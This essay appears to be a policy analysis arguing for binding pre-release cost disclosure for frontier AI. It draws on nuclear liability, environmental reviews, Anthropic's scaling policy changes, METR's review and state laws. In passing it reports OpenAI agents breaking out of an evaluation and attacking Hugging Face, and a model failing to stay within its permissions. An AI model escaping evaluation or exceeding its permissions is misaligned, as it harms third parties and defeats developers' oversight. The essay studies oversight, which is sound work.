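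Some good small companies probably also left because they didn't have the cash for a bond. Regulators have to weigh the loss of those companies against the damage. In AI, small developers would feel this effect, while the largest could easily afford a bond that covered ordinary accidents.

### Nuclear power and the limits of insurance

Owners of US nuclear power stations have to save for dismantling them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum with a formula, and owners report on their funds at least every two years. The minimum covers removing the radioactive parts of the plant but not storing the used fuel, so the full cost is higher.

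After share prices crashed in 2008, the NRC told the owners of 18 power stations that their decommissioning funds were falling short. Owners may take up to 60 years after closure to finish decommissioning, and the funds can grow in the meantime. That protects taxpayers if the investments do well and the company survives. There is little sign that the duty has affected whether anyone builds a reactor. Owners can pay into the fund over the decades the plant runs, so the cost matters little when they decide whether to build.

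Accidents come under a separate scheme, which began with an advance estimate of harm. In March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory published a study for the US government of the worst accident that a large reactor could plausibly have. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers were offering to cover $60 million.

Congress wanted reactors, but companies would not build any if a single accident could ruin them. Later that year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. The government would pay all but the first $60 million. The limit was 8% of the published damage estimate. Frank disclosure did change a decision in this case, but the change moved the risk from the companies to the public.

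Congress has since raised the limit and made the industry pay. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider further action. An accident that cost $100 billion would leave $84 billion without a guaranteed payer.

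The shared payment gives each owner a reason to care about safety at everyone else's reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how seriously they took it, although he stresses their fear that another accident would shut down the industry more than their fear of the shared payment. The cap weakens this incentive, because owners and insurers lose no more money in a $100 billion accident than in a $16 billion one.

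The best argument for a liability cap is that unlimited liability would only look stricter, since a bankrupt company can't pay its victims anyway. Financial assurance therefore suits losses such as fraud or deleted records much better than a catastrophe.

### Conditions under which decisions changed

The fields differ too much for anyone to calculate an average effect of disclosure, but the decisions that changed shared a few features.

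| Condition | What changed | How good the evidence is | What weakened the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate came out while alternatives were still open | US agencies changed the alternatives in 69 of 108 impact statements and credited public comments | Moderate, because it relies on the agencies' own explanations | Agencies seldom switched to a different preferred alternative |
| Somebody could stop or delay the project | Lawsuits delayed forest projects by years | Good for delay, weak for whether projects went ahead | Courts have deferred more to agencies since 2025 |
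| The funder withheld money until the review was finished | Experiments on dangerous viruses stopped, and only some resumed | Good for the pause, weak for the later reviews | A vague definition, private decisions and no control over privately funded work |
| Regular, comparable figures reached investors and senior managers | Injuries fell by 13% at US mines, and emissions by 8% at British companies | Good, because each study had a comparison group | The figures covered past harm, and no major project stopped |
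| The company had to put up money before it started | About 6% of Texas oil and gas producers left the business | Good for small companies | Low estimates, self-bonds and liability caps |

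## Tying the disclosure to the release decision

In other fields, decisions changed most clearly when someone could withhold money or permission until an assessment was complete. AI developers have mostly set such conditions for themselves, in voluntary safety policies that they can change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would not train or deploy such a model without stricter safeguards. A bad test result could therefore stop a release, whatever other companies were doing.

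In its explanation of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) writes that the pledge pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

Anthropic changed its rules while it was applying them. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and left some basic techniques out of others. It then allowed six months between rounds instead of three. In May 2025, the month it first activated the stricter safeguards, it decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic judged that the 2024 lapses posed minimal risk and called the 2025 change minor. Both judgements may be right, but Anthropic could change the standard it had to meet.

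Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
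- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".
- If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

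Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when outsiders would most want one. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

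Critics think this removes the policy's main purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including the abandoned pledge and computing deals worth $500 billion. Calvin also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that, he says, sets no binding rules for how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing costly choices, such as delaying the Mythos model and supporting export controls.

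Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit. In the hypothetical release, when three rivals have equally capable models, one developer's withdrawal prevents only $10 million of the $630 million in losses. But the argument depends on how close the rivals are and how weak their safeguards are, and Anthropic judges both itself. It could have kept a pledge that lapsed only when an independent body confirmed that rivals were close and their safeguards weak.

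### What the Risk Reports contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July. It describes the policy as how Anthropic aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. That is close to the purpose of a full-cost disclosure, but the accounting is much narrower because the policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage rules and research. A model could pass this comparison of risks and benefits without anyone estimating its effect on jobs or electricity bills.

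Anthropic makes the comparison in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must describe its competitors' models and explain how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the report. This process is better than publishing the marginal figure alone.

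Anthropic's Risk Reports don't accompany each new model. The company publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, but for a riskier model used internally, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish one. This timing is a weakness because staff may already be using the model before the analysis appears.

The wording also makes the reports hard to score. Anthropic describes them as quantifying risk, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses terms such as "very unlikely" and "low" for its main claims about misaligned models, and these can't be added to a cost statement.

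The August report is also a test of how well outsiders can check such documents. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's contribution, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

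METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training two more unreleased models, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The review came too late to inform decisions about the models it examined, though it could inform decisions about later ones.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the prospectus because a prospectus carries legal liability, while a voluntary policy mostly doesn't.

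Crossing the threshold triggers further safeguards and, if a Risk Report is heavily redacted, an external review, but it doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic publishes some goals with target dates that outsiders can follow. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic sets and grades these goals itself and calls them nonbinding.

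### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and late reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it is relaxing them. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

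Google DeepMind made a more conditional commitment. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether the others adopt them too.

OpenAI's clause is easier to check than the other two because it requires a public announcement. But each company judges its rivals itself, so two developers could lower their standards in turn, each citing the other as the reason. Neither framework calls for an estimate of ordinary losses such as fraud or lost wages.

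Developers have also published reports late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, having described the first version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Because Google's and OpenAI's explanations depended on how they classified the releases, a binding rule has to treat an experimental launch as a deployment and cover a new model even when its developer doesn't consider it a frontier model.

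### Decisions that changed in 2026

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the immediate reason was the model's failure to reliably stay within its permissions during internal safety tests. The tests followed a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks.

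The internal tests probably led directly to the Astra decision, and the incident probably made OpenAI less willing to accept a bad result. Regulators and the press were also watching closely by then, so their influence is hard to separate from these other factors. A public cost estimate seems to have played no part, since the public learned of the decision from a newspaper. If OpenAI had said beforehand which test result would stop the release, outsiders could judge whether the test or the pressure mattered more.

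In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing AI development and announced steps the company was taking itself. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act on human intentions). The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

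Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The decision therefore came before METR published its findings and before Anthropic declared the threshold met, so publication can't have caused it. METR's private investigation might have, because it ran for 11 weeks before the report appeared, and Anthropic's staff could have learned from the questions and data without any help from the public.

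The same blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It also doubts that the delay cost much, since new products came out on schedule before the share sale. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) replies that the delay was only one of several costly steps, which also included moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two more steps: a pause in the general release of new frontier models, and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to develop later ones.

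The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

| Decision | Most likely direct cause | Part played by published disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | None apparent |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, after the incident | None apparent |
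| Anthropic delays training its next model | Internal judgement about security and alignment | The prospectus recorded the delay after the decision |

These cases suggest that testing and private outside access are more likely than publication to delay a release. But they come from a year of unusual alarm. In a calmer year, a company might ignore the same test result, but a rule would still apply.

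### What the law requires before deployment

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk, but they can publish it at the moment of launch, which leaves no time for anyone to respond before the model is released.

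The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

The words "single incident" exclude most of the misuse in the hypothetical release. The risk model's forecast is 1,100 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, or $1.1 billion in all. The total is above the threshold, but the cost of a typical attack is a thousandth of the threshold. The developer could leave the whole amount out of its summary if no single attack could plausibly become a catastrophe.

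New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois's law adds audits, which can reveal whether a developer's safety documents are true, but an auditor checking a catastrophic-risk plan has little reason to ask about costs the plan doesn't mention.

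The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time it puts the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The developer also promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. This comes closest of the four to a release condition, although the developer chooses the criteria.

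| Rule | What it adds before or at release | External costs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Smaller attacks and accidents, lost wages, creators' income, pollution, electricity bills |
| RAISE Act | Similar reporting, from 2027 | Largely the same costs |
| Illinois's audit law | Outside checks on safety documents | Costs outside the documents under audit |
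| EU Code of Practice | A detailed report to the AI Office and a decision on whether risk is acceptable | Most lost wages, creators' income and effects on bills |

The Code covers more than California's law because it lists large-scale manipulation among its main risks and has developers look for other harms to society. The energy records that the AI Act requires still leave out some costs, because a figure in watt-hours doesn't show who breathes the smoke or pays for the power line.

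### Design of a binding disclosure

The public version of the cost statement should include every line, with the range of each cost and who bears it. A regulator and an independent reviewer need the full calculations. Employees can also catch mistakes. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff, who can challenge a public version that leaves out something important. The board should receive the outside review before it votes.

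Disclosing the costs a month before release would match the 30 days that Anthropic gives its reviewers. In the hypothetical release, six months of waiting cost customers $150 million, so one month costs about $25 million. Moving from immediate to staged release is worth a net $250 million if no rival releases a similar model. In that case, if the board would otherwise release at once, the month is worth its cost when the review has more than a 10% chance of persuading the board to stage the release. If rivals are about to release similar models, the month probably isn't worth its cost, because staging then prevents very little harm.

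A fixed deadline also protects the developer from long delays. The US Department of Energy's full environmental impact statements took 33 months on average, longer than leading AI models usually stay in use. The disclosure period should start before large-scale internal use, with a shorter first report.

Developers shouldn't choose who reviews their disclosures. Anthropic's rules usefully forbid reviewers with a financial interest in the company and require the Trust to approve them, but Anthropic still makes the selection. A regulator could assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers. The reviewers would need access to the underlying data and permission to publish their disagreements. They can't verify a forecast as they would an electricity meter reading, so they should check the inputs, repeat the arithmetic and produce their own estimates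 of the largest cost items.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every twelve minutes on average. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a month's head start is worth $200 million to a developer. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from skipping the report even if the fine were certain. A $1 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 20%. A simpler penalty for a missing estimate is to bar the developer from releasing the model until it files one. For false estimates, the law should punish developers for hiding data or inventing inputs, but not for honest errors. A developer that could be fined for every wrong forecast would publish ranges too wide to be useful.

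**Triggers for delay.** Someone has to set these before the results come in. The one-page statement for the hypothetical release could have three:

- The developer holds the release if the top of the plausible range for added catastrophic risk exceeds the limit of 1 in 50,000 a year, as it does here.
- It chooses the staged plan if staging prevents more harm than it costs customers, as it does here unless rivals are about to release similar models.
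- It runs a trial before deciding if an untested assumption accounts for more than half of the total, as the time people spend checking answers does.

A trigger also needs a rule for inconclusive results. METR's best estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would carry on if a threshold of two applied to the best estimate, but would have to act if it applied to the top of the interval. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that inconclusive results will be common, so the choice of which figure to use may matter more than the threshold. For harms that can't be reversed, uncertainty should count in favour of delay.

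Developers have good reason to withhold working attack methods, personal data and details of their security. Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report on the company's acceleration of AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

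thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the central question. Anthropic's own policy sensibly treats a report as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A law could use the same test and require a full outside review of any report that fails it. Most of the cost statement would pass easily, because publishing the number of tonnes, jobs or expected thefts doesn't help an attacker.

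### Objections to making it binding

Companies may respond with boilerplate, as they did when they began warning about cyberattacks in every filing. Requiring numbers would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it, since a developer can copy a competitor's range or hire a consultant whose estimates are always moderate. The outside estimate is the better protection, because the developer would have to explain any large difference between that estimate and its own.

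A more serious worry is that a detailed report could help attackers. Criminals can learn which model to steal or try to trick just from the result that it can complete a difficult attack. The developer can give that part of the report to the regulator at once and delay publishing it until defenders have had time to repair their systems. The public will then sometimes know less than it would like before a dangerous release, but it would still learn the estimated losses and the kinds of people likely to bear them.

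Developers also fear that an open company will lose to a secretive one. A law that covers every large developer in a market removes most of that disadvantage at home, but not abroad. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a 30-day wait would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it, unless the developer carried on with other work. Losing that time matters if the lead makes the world safer, which people dispute. The report itself costs little compared with running the model. The Department of Energy's statements cost $5.8 million on average, about 0.2% of the $2.9 billion it costs to run the hypothetical model for a year.

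Finally, a developer may treat disclosure as permission to release a model, arguing that people knew the danger because it had warned them of enormous harm. That argument is reasonable against an investor who read the warning and bought the shares, but it has no force against a hospital patient who never used the model. The law should therefore state that disclosure is no defence against a victim's claim, and the trigger should apply however candid the report is.

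### Liability, insurance, taxes and licences

| Tool | Losses it suits best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Deleted records and other harm with an identifiable victim and cause | Harm spread thinly, untraceable causes, losses larger than the company |
| Insurance or a bond | Accidents frequent enough to price | Catastrophes that insurers can't cover |
| Tax | Emissions and other harm that rises steadily with use | Harm that depends on who the user is |
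| Licence | Irreversible or extreme harm | A regulator that is slow, poorly informed or too close to the industry |
| Disclosure | Any cost that someone can estimate or at least name | Nobody has to act on it |

A tax handles some costs better than any report. If a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $190 of damage and each kilowatt-hour emits 345 grams, the climate damage comes to about 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer taxed at that rate would have a reason to make long agent tasks more efficient, and its board wouldn't need to weigh the climate damage again at each release. But a tax on requests would be a clumsy way to reduce cyberattacks, because it would charge legitimate users and attackers the same.

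Liability and insurance can cover the accidents, but not the $10 trillion catastrophe. An insurer that expected to lose $73 million a year from accidents would charge at least that much and would have its own reasons to check the estimate.

Only a licensing requirement lets a public authority refuse the release. An October 2026 article in Common Dreams argues for such a requirement and calls on Congress to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Its principle is that a company shouldn't disclose a risk of catastrophe to humanity and then sell its shares before any public authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment.

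The argument begins with limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. The article justifies this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation deals with the harm a company does to others. Nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the state has to act beforehand. The article adds that a share sale makes later restraint harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and about 80% of that could not be cancelled. Once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would also lose money from a slowdown.

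The proposed licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, as well as insurance and compensation funds. It would also require a power to halt training, which no computing contract could override. Executives who certified a model as safe without due care would be personally liable.

The case for a licence is stronger than the case for postponing the sale. Anthropic was already deploying its models as a private company, so postponing the sale alone wouldn't have stopped deployment. It would also have delayed the public prospectus from which outsiders learned of the training delay and the threshold. The worry about shareholders is plausible but has barely been tested. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the price rose, but the delay was only six weeks.

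Part of the proposal would work without a licence. The article proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission hold up the offering until Anthropic disclosed who would bear the cost of a catastrophe, what insurance existed, and whether its contracts allowed a safety pause without penalty. The same information belongs in any release disclosure. If a pause would trigger large payments to a data-centre owner, the board has less freedom to delay a release than it appears to have.

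Amodei's November essay also moves partway toward licensing. He proposes risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain abilities without corresponding improvements in safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry woefully inadequate, because it rests on the assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

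A licensing authority would need much of the information in a full-cost disclosure, so disclosure and licensing work better together. The disclosure supplies the estimate of the costs, taxes and liability make the developer pay for ordinary harm, and the licence is for harm that nobody could pay for. If legislators won't create a licence, a disclosure with a mandatory waiting period is the next best option, because it at least gives courts and regulators time to use the powers they have.

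### Checklist for judging a disclosure

- Which decision does it cover, and could the developer still change that decision on the day of publication?
- Had staff or selected customers already been using the model?
- Does it cover resources, work, misuse and accidents, public information, and catastrophe, with "not estimated" wherever a figure is missing?
- Does it give both the total for all similar models and the amount this release adds?
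- Can a reader of the public version redo the largest line?
- Who chose and paid the reviewer, and what could the developer remove from the review?
- Did the board see the outside estimate before it voted?
- Which result would have delayed the release, and did the developer fix it before seeing the results?
- Who decides whether the trigger applies, and what happens if the evidence is unclear?
- Has the developer recently relaxed a threshold that this model was about to cross?
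- Do the forecasts of sales, job cuts and energy use match what the developer tells investors and suppliers?
- Would a delay break a computing contract or a promise to customers?
- How much money is available for victims, and who bears the losses above that amount?
- What does the developer lose if the report is false or never appears?
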